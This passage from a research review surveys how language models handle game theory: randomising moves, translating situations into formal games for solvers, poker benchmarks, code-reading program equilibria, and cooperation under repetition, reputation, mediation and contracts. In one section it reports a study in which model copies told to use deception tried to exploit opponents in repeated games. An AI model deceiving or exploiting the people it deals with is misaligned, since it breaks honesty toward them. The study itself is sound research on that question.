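An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), looked only at the decision to randomise. Models played a game based on a Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each of them once, choosing in secret every round. The faster horse wins a point, and equally fast horses split it. In every round, the program suggested a horse picked at random from those the player had left, so a model could randomise by accepting the suggestion.

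It is an equilibrium for both players to choose at random every round. If the opponent does so, then whatever order a player uses, each of their horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's, so no plan does better than another.

Yang classed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as strong models, and GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro as weak. The weak models mostly ignored the random suggestions under every prompt. Doubao tended to race its fastest horses early and never adapted. The strong models followed the suggestions more often when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, and when they faced each other. Against weak models, they chose their own moves and won more often. Yang interprets this as exploiting predictable opponents, which would be better than playing the equilibrium.

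The evidence is limited because each pair of models played only ten tournaments. If a model randomises after reading that it should, it may only be following advice. The split between strong and weak models is also little evidence about reasoning training, since Gemini ran with its thinking off and o4-mini was the only reasoning model. Under the prompt that told the story, o4-mini initially guessed that random play was the equilibrium but abandoned that guess as it reasoned further.

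Yang's strong models and most of Foster's struggled to work out on their own that they should randomise, and how. Foster's results suggest that a model with a source of random numbers can follow a set of probabilities almost exactly when someone else supplies them, for instance from a solver.

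## Do solvers and other tools bring play closer to equilibrium?

A language model can translate a situation into a formal game, run a solver to find an equilibrium or a best response, and act on the result. The solver does the calculation, which models often get wrong, but each of these steps can introduce errors.

### One small negotiation

Suppose Ana's assistant, a language model, is arranging a meeting with Ben. A Monday meeting is worth 10 points to Ana and 5 to Ben, and a Tuesday meeting is worth 6 to Ana and 8 to Ben. Ben has a one in four chance of being away on Monday, and only he knows whether he will be. The assistant proposes one day, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get nothing.

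Ben does best by accepting any day he can make, so proposing Monday earns Ana 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points on average. Proposing Tuesday earns her 6, so the solver should recommend Monday.

The translation can be wrong even if all its payoffs are right. The assistant doesn't know whether Ben is away, so the formal game has to put the two cases in one information set, which is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart. If the translation leaves this out, the solver will solve the game as if Ana could see Ben's calendar, and will recommend Monday if he is free and Tuesday if he isn't. That plan would earn 9 points on average, but the assistant can't carry it out.

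A solver can also compute correctly and return an unhelpful equilibrium. Suppose Ben plans to refuse Monday whether or not he is away. Ana's best response is to propose Tuesday, and Ben's plan doesn't hurt him because Monday is never proposed. These strategies also form a Nash equilibrium, although Ben would have no reason to refuse Monday if he weren't away. Two-player poker avoids this problem because one player's winnings are the other's losses. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does.

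Finally, the assistant may not act on the solution properly. If it writes that Monday would be ideal but Tuesday also works, Ben will choose Tuesday, and Ana will get 6 points instead of an average of 7.5.

### Translating a description into a game

Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) tested the translation step, called autoformalisation, in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o read descriptions of 18 games and write code that builds each game as a tree in Gambit, a program that can compute the game's equilibria. Each model made five attempts per game, and the researchers checked the trees by hand.

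The GameInterpreter method has two stages. In the first, the model sees three worked examples and writes only the information sets. In the second, it builds the rest of the tree. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and can try again up to three times. The table shows the share of all attempts that produced a correct tree, with and without the first stage. In games with perfect information, players know every earlier move.

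| Model | Perfect information: without, with first stage (%) | Imperfect information: without, with first stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| GPT-4 | 83, 86 | 4, 49 |
| GPT-4o | 89, 100 | 16, 73 |

Without the first stage, even GPT-4o nearly always failed on games where players lacked some information, including simple ones. It got rock-paper-scissors wrong in all five attempts. A game tree has to put one player's move before the other's, even when they move at the same time. Unless an information set hides the first player's choice, the second player can see it and win every round. With the first stage, GPT-4o got rock-paper-scissors right every time.

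A tree with a missing information set is still valid code, so the solver would return an equilibrium of the wrong game without an error message. Checking by hand works for small trees, such as those in this test. The largest, for a simple card game called Kuhn poker, had only 30 possible endings, and GPT-4o translated it correctly in two of five attempts. All three models tested are several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

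Games with two players and two actions each are much easier for models to translate. In 2024, Mensfelt and colleagues used a language model to translate 112 descriptions into a logic-programming format. Almost all were versions of five classic games, mostly retold as everyday stories. Deng and colleagues report that the translations were all correct for the stag hunt and for hawk–dove, another name for Chicken, but that some were wrong for the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and matching pennies. GameInterpreter translated all 112 correctly, 102 on the first attempt and the rest on the second. Both studies allowed up to five attempts and stopped at the first correct one, which requires someone who can recognise a correct translation.

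About half of these descriptions gave no numerical payoffs, and Deng and colleagues accepted any numbers that fitted the description. Numbers that fit may still lead to a poor choice. For example, Ana prefers Monday whether Tuesday is worth 6 points or 8, but her assistant should propose Tuesday if it is worth 8.

### Putting solver advice into a conversation

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested the whole workflow on conversations between two copies of a PaLM 2 model. In one domain, the players schedule a meeting without knowing each other's available or preferred days, and the solver chooses the day to propose. In another, they trade fruit, and the solver chooses a tone, such as assertive or submissive. In the third, they debate a topic, and the solver chooses between appeals to logic, character and emotion.

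The game tree branches wherever a player can choose an instruction, and again for the messages the model might write in response. A language model reads each finished conversation and assigns the payoffs. The solver then finds a strategy for the tree, and the dialogue model receives the recommended instruction in its prompt.

The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. An action's regret is how much more a player would have earned by choosing it. CFR plays the game against itself many times, adds up the regret for each action at every decision, and shifts towards the actions with the most regret. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker in scheduling and trading, where both players can gain.

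Gemp and colleagues therefore measured how close the result was to equilibrium. They first had both players ignore the solver and calculated what one player would gain by switching to its advice. They then had both players follow the advice and calculated what one player would gain by switching to the best alternative.

| Domain | Gain from adopting the advice | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
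| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The advice brought play closer to equilibrium in all three domains, because players gained only about a quarter as much by abandoning it as by adopting it. In the debates, a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, so a gain of 0.106 is substantial.

However, these figures cover only the instructions in the game tree, so a player could still gain by doing something the tree leaves out, such as lying about which days are free. To widen the choice, the researchers also tried a method that generates new instructions, keeps the one that earns the most against the current equilibrium, and solves the game again.

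Errors in acting and translation also remained. A separate model identified the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 debate messages, so the dialogue model may not always have followed the advice. The payoffs also depended on a language model's judgement. The researchers could check its judgements against known values for scheduling and trading, where the larger PaLM 2 model's average error was often below 10 per cent, but not for debate, which has no known values.

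### Giving a poker player a solver

Payoffs in poker are easy to determine because the players can count their chips. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested how well models play without help. They used Leduc Hold'em, a small game with a six-card deck, and Limit Texas Hold'em, which uses a full deck but fixes the size of bets. Each model played 50 deals against each opponent, then replayed them with the seats swapped.

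The equilibrium opponents were CFR+, which is a faster version of CFR, and DeepCFR, which uses a neural network to approximate CFR in the larger game. The table shows each model's total winnings against them over 100 games. The last two rows show the same 7-billion-parameter model after two kinds of training.

| Model | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit Texas, against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −114 | −323.5 |
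| Qwen2.5-7B | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −25 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, expert examples and regret reward | −34 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, solver calls (ToolPoker) | −3 | −5 |

Every unaided model lost to the solvers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models lost less, but GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini lost more than Qwen2.5-72B in the larger game. Some models could beat weaker opponents. For example, in Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from one program trained by reinforcement learning and 60.5 from another.

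The smaller differences may be luck. Up to 99 chips can change hands in a single game of Limit Texas Hold'em, and the results have no margins of error. Over multiple games, o4-mini lost 105 chips to one of the reinforcement-learning programs and won 111 from another.

#### Errors in reasoning and action

Dai and colleagues also read the models' explanations. GPT-4o described a king and a ten as a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

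To see how common such errors were, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations from each of five models. It gave 0 to 2 points each for principled reasoning, factual accuracy, and choosing an action that matched the reasoning. In Leduc, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 for factual accuracy and 1.53 for matching actions, while o4-mini scored 1.56 for accuracy and 1.85 for matching actions. The models sometimes chose actions that didn't match their reasoning, but factual errors were the larger problem in all of them.

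#### Training without a solver at the table

Dai and colleagues then tried to correct these errors through training. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert play. The actions came from CFR+, and a language model wrote the explanations by following templates of professional reasoning. Next they used reinforcement learning, scoring each decision instead of the whole hand. The score compared the chosen action's regret, as computed by a CFR solver, with the average regret of all the available actions.

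This training halved the model's losses to CFR+ in Leduc, from 68.5 chips to 34, and cut its losses to DeepCFR from 101 to 70.2. Versions without the expert examples, or with a reward only for the final outcome, lost more to CFR+.

The model's explanations improved more than its play did. Its score for principled reasoning in Leduc rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's 1.80, although o4-mini lost far less to CFR+. Its score for facts rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, because it still didn't judge its cards as well as an expert would. The researchers had used the same three scores to select the training examples, which probably helped the model produce explanations that the grader rated highly.

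#### Calling the solver

The final system, ToolPoker, lets the model call a solver during play. One call returns the recommended action, the chance of winning and each player's likely hands. Dai and colleagues added these calls to the expert examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching the solver's action and for using the tool correctly.

ToolPoker lost only 3 chips to CFR+ and 5 to DeepCFR, and it won between 60 and 63 chips from each of the three reinforcement-learning programs in Limit Texas Hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute the losses to occasional mistakes in calling the solver, but over 100 games the losses could also be due to chance.

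A player who always follows an equilibrium solver should break even against the solver on average, so ToolPoker's result mainly shows that a small model can learn to call a solver and follow its output. Training on small matrix games can change how a model plays on its own, but most of ToolPoker's improvement depends on access to the solver.

### Frontier models in full poker

No-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has too many possible positions to write out as a game tree. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested models without tools on the two-player version against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium.

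Each model played 5,000 hands, and the researchers adjusted the results for luck. They measured winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two mandatory bets at the start of each hand. Strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

GPT-4 lost 136.2, more than twice as much as a program that folds whenever it can. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. The losses of OpenAI's models fell by almost 90 per cent in less than three years. Some remaining errors were very basic. For example, GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards shared a suit in about 2 per cent of hands.

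These losses don't measure exploitability, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. It gains from actions that are bad in themselves, but it doesn't exploit predictable play.

Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, because they tend to choose one action for each hand instead of mixing between actions. For example, before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only when it held one of the very best hands. An observant opponent would know that a re-raise meant a very strong hand and could fold.

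#### Playing against other models

Winning against other models isn't good evidence of equilibrium play either. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 hands of no-limit poker against one another. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 came third with 27.1, Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2.

Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands, far more than Opus 4.5 (22.3) or Gemini 3 Pro (30.1). Players had more chips in that test than in *Game Arena* and couldn't see earlier hands. But even in *Game Arena*, Grok 4 beat only three of its nine opponents, and its total came from winning heavily against the weaker ones, especially GPT-5 mini.

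The same models ranked differently in other games. Gemini 3 Pro was near the bottom in poker but came first in chess and in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion. Even within poker, the ranking depends on the measure. In *Poker Arena* (2026), a Claude model won the most chips of seven frontier models but came fifth on an average of nine measures of play.

#### Expert rules instead of a solver

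Li, Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *PokerSkill* that models can play expert-level poker without a solver or extra training. They think models know the principles of good play but often apply the wrong one or misread the situation. In one hand from the GTO Wizard tests, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours, counting the shared cards, but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

PokerSkill is designed to prevent such errors with ordinary software. Before every decision, a program classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then adds the relevant advice to the prompt and lets the model choose only from a few reasonable actions. For instance, the program gives each hand a budget for how much betting it can support, and each earlier bet uses up some of it.

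The table shows the results against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| No model, rules only | – | −13.2 |

The rules alone lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 alone, but the two together lost less than half as much. GPT-5.5 therefore improved on the rules, probably by choosing well when they allowed several actions. The improvement for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance, because its result with PokerSkill has a standard error of 6.4.

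"Expert-level" is a generous description, because all three models still lost and nobody tested human experts against the same opponent. Li and colleagues base the claim partly on a comparison with Slumbot, a champion poker program from 2018, which had lost 19.4 to GTO Wizard AI in a separate match.

PokerSkill works "without solvers" only in the sense that it doesn't call one during play. Human experts who had studied solver results wrote its rules, which include tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand. PokerSkill and ToolPoker therefore both depend on equilibrium calculations. For PokerSkill, experts turned those calculations into general advice beforehand, while ToolPoker gets an answer for the exact position.

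### Strategies written as programs

A model can also write a program that plays the whole game. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to search for equilibria. The system keeps a pool of programs and computes an equilibrium mix of them. A language model then writes a new Python program to beat the mix, the system adds it to the pool, and the cycle repeats.

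They tested three ways of writing the programs. In the simplest, the model wrote each program in a single attempt. In the second, it revised the program until it beat the mix or ran out of attempts. In the third, called AlphaEvolve, it repeatedly modified the best programs from a larger population.

The table shows results for repeated Leduc Hold'em against three test opponents: one that always calls, one that always folds, and the equilibrium strategy from CFR+. The exploitability scores are approximate because they are based on these three opponents.

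| Method | Average winnings | Approximate exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, single attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Programs, revised | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Programs, AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The best programs won more than the equilibrium strategy and were only slightly exploitable by this measure. They estimated their chances of winning and bet more aggressively against passive opponents, which the fixed CFR+ strategy couldn't do. But the measure used only three test opponents, so a low score doesn't rule out another opponent that could easily beat the programs.

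In repeated rock-paper-scissors, Hennes and colleagues tested the programs against 43 others from past competitions. The revised programs won an average of 159.8 points by detecting patterns in their opponents' moves. Gemma 3 27B won 193.2 when it chose every move itself, but it was more exploitable. Equilibrium play would have won about zero points, so a high score required best-responding to predictable opponents.

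Programs are also readable, take almost no compute to run once written, and can call a random-number generator, which fixes the main problem Foster found with mixed strategies. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues held six-player poker tournaments between model-written programs, and Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write, test and revise programs that have to cooperate with partners they haven't played with before.

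#### When players can read each other's code

Programs can also create new equilibria if each can read the other before acting. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from earlier, suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. Both cooperate and get 2 points each. A player who alone switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though both players care only about their own points. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

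Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand such code by showing them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The reasoning model o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. Asking chat models to reason step by step improved all their scores.

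The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs for two repeated games and revise them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player who takes a coin of the opponent's colour gains one point while the opponent loses two. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

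Deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't earn much more than them. All three types generally did best against cooperative copies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

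Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compared only three types and didn't test whether some other program could do better against the winners. After the first version, the programs also used the opponent's code less and relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many resembled tit-for-tat, so much of the cooperation may have come from repeating the game instead of reading the code.

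### Who chooses the payoffs

Solvers and programs can make a system much better at maximising the payoffs it has been given, but they can't check whether those payoffs are the right ones. Suppose Ana cares about Ben's points as much as her own. Proposing Monday is then worth 0.75 × (10 + 5) = 11.25 to her, and proposing Tuesday is worth 6 + 8 = 14. The solver would now recommend Tuesday instead of Monday. Both recommendations are correct for their version of the game, and only Ana can say which version describes what she wants.

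The need to tell a model its aim is easy to overlook in poker, because people assume the aim is to win chips. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues stated it in their prompt anyway, arguing that a model could otherwise reasonably play cautiously to protect its money, or play to entertain. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, copies of Kimi K2 wrote different kinds of programs because they were given different instructions.

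A model that plays close to equilibrium with a solver's help may therefore only be passing on the solution to a problem that somebody else defined. It hasn't necessarily become more selfish or better at strategic reasoning. In most real negotiations, nobody writes down the payoffs, so the model has to estimate them when it translates the situation into a game. If its estimate of what Ana wants is wrong, even a perfect solver will give her the wrong advice.

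## Do classical predictions become more accurate as models improve?

Classical theory may not predict how a model plays, even when everyone agrees on the payoffs. A theory can accurately predict the action a model takes, such as defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It can also accurately predict how play shifts when the payoffs or rules change, for instance when the two players become likely to meet again.

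A model can choose the predicted action without responding to the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues showed models bare payoff tables for six kinds of game. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, defected in every prisoner's dilemma, as predicted, but never reached the best outcome in the 28 games where one action was best for both players. It apparently picked the same option every time, regardless of the payoffs, and it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the prisoner's dilemma.

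### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on both kinds of accuracy, because they kept the models and payoffs fixed while changing the rules. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, and two chat models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They prompted each model to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral names. Every combination of models played each game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

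Two of the four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report and a public goods game with three players and a factor of 1.5. The other two take more steps to solve. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both charge 5, either could earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to 4. A price of 4 never does worse than 5, so a careful player rules out 5. With 5 ruled out, 3 never does worse than 4, and repeating this reasoning leaves only 2.

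In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put in more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. The investor's points are listed first.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor doesn't invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The partner's dominant action is to keep the returns. The investor has no dominant action, but an investor who realises that the partner will keep the returns does better not to invest.

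In a single round, every model except GPT-4o nearly always chose the equilibrium action. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff equals 1 plus the cooperation rate. It was 1.097, so about 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative. GPT-4o was one of six models, so cooperating half the time would account for about eight of those ten percentage points. It averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed by defecting.

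Tewolde and colleagues guessed from the newer chat models' defections that developers now train such models on reasoning traces. GPT-4o was the only older model in their study, so the study alone is weak evidence of a trend. But Cobben and colleagues found something similar with 14 models. On bare prisoner's dilemma tables, both copies of GPT-4o defected in about 30 per cent of games, both copies of Llama-3.3-70B in about half, and every other model in at least 93 per cent. Classical predictions of a model's action therefore seem to have become more accurate in small games with a single equilibrium.

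### Rules that make cooperation an equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players get new partners each round but can see a partner's recent history, and in a fuller version they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, players can let a mediator, whose instructions are public, decide for them. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and played with the one that won.

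Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and reputation can all support cooperation among selfish players. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, players can get that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium under mediation or contracts. They can also do so under repetition, or under reputation with full histories, as long as another round is likely enough. These equilibria are also subgame perfect, so they don't depend on threats a player would be unwilling to carry out.

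The proof uses much the same threat each time: everyone cooperates unless somebody breaks the arrangement, and then everyone returns to the original equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing, because the mediator then defects.

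A contract can even make cooperation the dominant strategy. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 2. A lone cooperator earns 0 from the game and 2 from the contract, while the defector earns 3 and pays 2. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

Reputation is harder because players have to punish defectors without getting a bad name for it. In the proof, a player loses good standing by defecting against someone in good standing, but not by defecting against someone who has lost it. To judge whether a partner's past defection was justified, a player therefore needs to know what that partner's earlier partners had done. In the experiments, players saw only three past rounds. For short histories, the researchers prove a weaker result, in which some of the threats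 to punish defectors may not be credible.

The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, averaged over the four games. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | All six models equally common (%) | After simulated selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, full histories | 23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 32 | – |
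| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Every change moved play in the direction that theory allows, and when the models explained a choice, they mostly cited their own payoff and equilibrium play. But the theorem does not explain why contracts worked more than three times as well as reputation. Full histories also worked slightly worse than partial ones, although the theorem depends on them.

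The mechanisms that did best probably require less guessing about what other players will do. Of the contracts that models proposed, 94 per cent in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, so a player under such a contract didn't need to predict their choices. Under the reputation mechanism, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58 per cent of their explanations. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet, which is close to the opposite of rewarding a good reputation.

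#### Selection among the six models

For the last column, the researchers simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn more, starting with equal shares for all six models and running for 1,000 steps. In the one-shot games, this drove out cooperative models such as GPT-4o and left everyone worse off. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the switching removed the models that handled the new rules badly, and the players achieved nearly all the possible gain.

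The earlier argument that competition will favour selfish agents therefore depends on the rules they compete under. But the simulation is limited because it only changes the shares of six fixed models, so nobody can enter a new agent designed to exploit the cooperators. It also starts from an even mix of models. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all of these rules, so a population that began with mostly defectors might have stayed that way.

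### How likely another round has to be

Classical theory makes a sharper prediction when a game is repeated. Players should be unable to sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is too low. Suppose two players have cooperated so far in the prisoner's dilemma, and each will defect forever if the other defects. A player who defects now earns 3 instead of 2 in this round, but 1 instead of 2 in every later round.

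If δ is the probability that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is a best response if the expected loss from defecting is at least as large as the gain, which requires δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. Below 1/2, no threat can sustain cooperation in every round, since permanent defection is the worst punishment one player can impose on the other. Tewolde and colleagues used δ = 0.8, which means a player expects four more rounds, so defecting would gain 1 point and lose an expected 4.

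The same calculation gives a threshold for each of the other games. In the trust game, only the partner can gain by defecting.

| Game | Gain from defecting once | Loss in each later round | Threshold for δ | Possible gain achieved at δ = 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 77 |
| Public goods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33 |
| Trust game | 10 | 6 | 0.625 | 89 |

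All four thresholds are below 0.8, so cooperation was possible in every game. But the models did worst in two games where, in theory, cooperation is no harder than in the prisoner's dilemma. One of these, the traveller's dilemma, should have been the easiest of the four. In the trust game, the two players earn 20 points between them whenever the investor invests, whether or not the partner shares, so the 89 per cent figure measures only how often investors invested. Investors would presumably have stopped if their partners had kept taking everything.

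Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models do well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because their training text contains so much about it. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before any other player had defected.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ, the probability of another round, in the prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated about 86 per cent of the time at 0.7, 77 per cent at 0.8 and 84 per cent at 0.9. All three values are well above the threshold, so this comparison doesn't test it. Under reputation with partial histories, cooperation fell as δ rose, from 54 per cent at 0.7 to 32 per cent at 0.9, which they call counterintuitive.

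Part of that fall could come from the scoring. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each round by its probability of being reached, so the first round counts for about 30 per cent of the score when δ is 0.7 and 13 per cent when δ is 0.9. If models cooperate most in the first round, before there is any history to respond to, a lower δ raises the score even if the models play the same way.

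#### Going below the threshold

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the King's College London and Oxford study of differences between developers' models, did include matches with a continuation probability below one half. Its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also give a threshold of 1/2, since a player gains 2 by defecting and then loses 2 in each later round. The prompt included the probability that the match would end and an instruction to maximise total score.

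Each tournament began with two copies each of ten fixed strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model, for a total of 24 players. All the players played one another, the more successful ones gained copies, and this process ran for five phases. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
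| 0.75 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini's play changed as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini's moved slightly the other way. At the 0.25 setting, 146 of 148 sampled explanations from Gemini mentioned how long the match might last. One explanation from GPT-4o mini included the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, but the model still cooperated, and the reason given was to build trust.

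By the end of that tournament, Gemini had grown from 2 players to 16, and the other eight players used a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. GPT-4o mini had no players left by the third phase. The two models' average scores were close, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, but they aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when there were still cooperators, while Gemini's average includes later phases in which nearly everyone defected.

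Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once and tested nothing between 0.25 and 0.75, so Gemini's fall could have begun anywhere in that range. At 0.25, three quarters of matches end after a single move, so this condition is close to another test of one-shot play. The study also can't show whether newer models respond better to the threshold, because the older pair, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, never played below it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, unlike GPT-4o mini, has a built-in reasoning mode, so the contrast between them may have as much to do with reasoning as with the developer.

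### Games with several equilibria

Above the threshold, classical theory rules out very little. If a prisoner's dilemma continues to another round with probability 0.8, the players can in equilibrium cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or cooperate for a while and then stop. Cooperation rates of zero and 100 per cent are both consistent with the theory, so it would be odd to credit it with an accurate prediction in either case.

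More rational players aren't necessarily more predictable in such games. A rational player should cooperate if it expects its partner to reciprocate, and defect if it expects constant defection. Rational players best-respond to their beliefs, but the payoffs don't determine what those beliefs should be. Kang's theorem about agents that learn has the same gap, since it shows that play will settle near some equilibrium but not which one.

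Models can fall short of the best outcome even when the players' interests don't conflict. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting stag together for 5 points each. The models averaged 3.67 points in a single round. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.42, slightly less than the much cheaper Qwen3-30B and well below the 4.31 of Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning off.

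Theory was far less accurate in the battle of the sexes, which has two equilibria that the players rank differently. When Cobben and colleagues gave two copies of a model only the payoffs, the copies reached one of the two equilibria in about 24 per cent of games, averaged over 14 models, compared with 91 per cent for the single equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached an equilibrium in 11 per cent of battle of the sexes games. Each copy tended to choose its own preferred option, so the same reasoning led the two copies to choices that didn't match.

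Newer models had no clear advantage. GPT-5.1 reached an equilibrium in 14 per cent of these games and the small GPT-5 Nano in 37 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rate, 97 per cent, but it seems to have picked the same option every time, regardless of the payoffs. The measure leaves out the mixed equilibrium, in which players also fail to match fairly often, but mixing does not easily explain a match rate of only 11 per cent.

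Describing the same games as realistic situations raised the average to nearly half, perhaps because the details gave both copies a reason to expect the same option. Forecasting play in a game like this requires knowing what the models expect of each other, and those expectations come from their training, the wording of the prompt or earlier rounds.

### From payoff tables to risk scenarios

Stories have the opposite effect on predictions about the prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues based their 1,535 scenarios on entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways in which AI could cause harm. The scenarios include the arms race described earlier, hospitals that could rush patients into a drug trial, and companies that could release a system before checking it. The table shows how often both copies of a model cooperated in the 490 prisoner's dilemmas.

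| Model | As a story (%) | Payoffs only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 |
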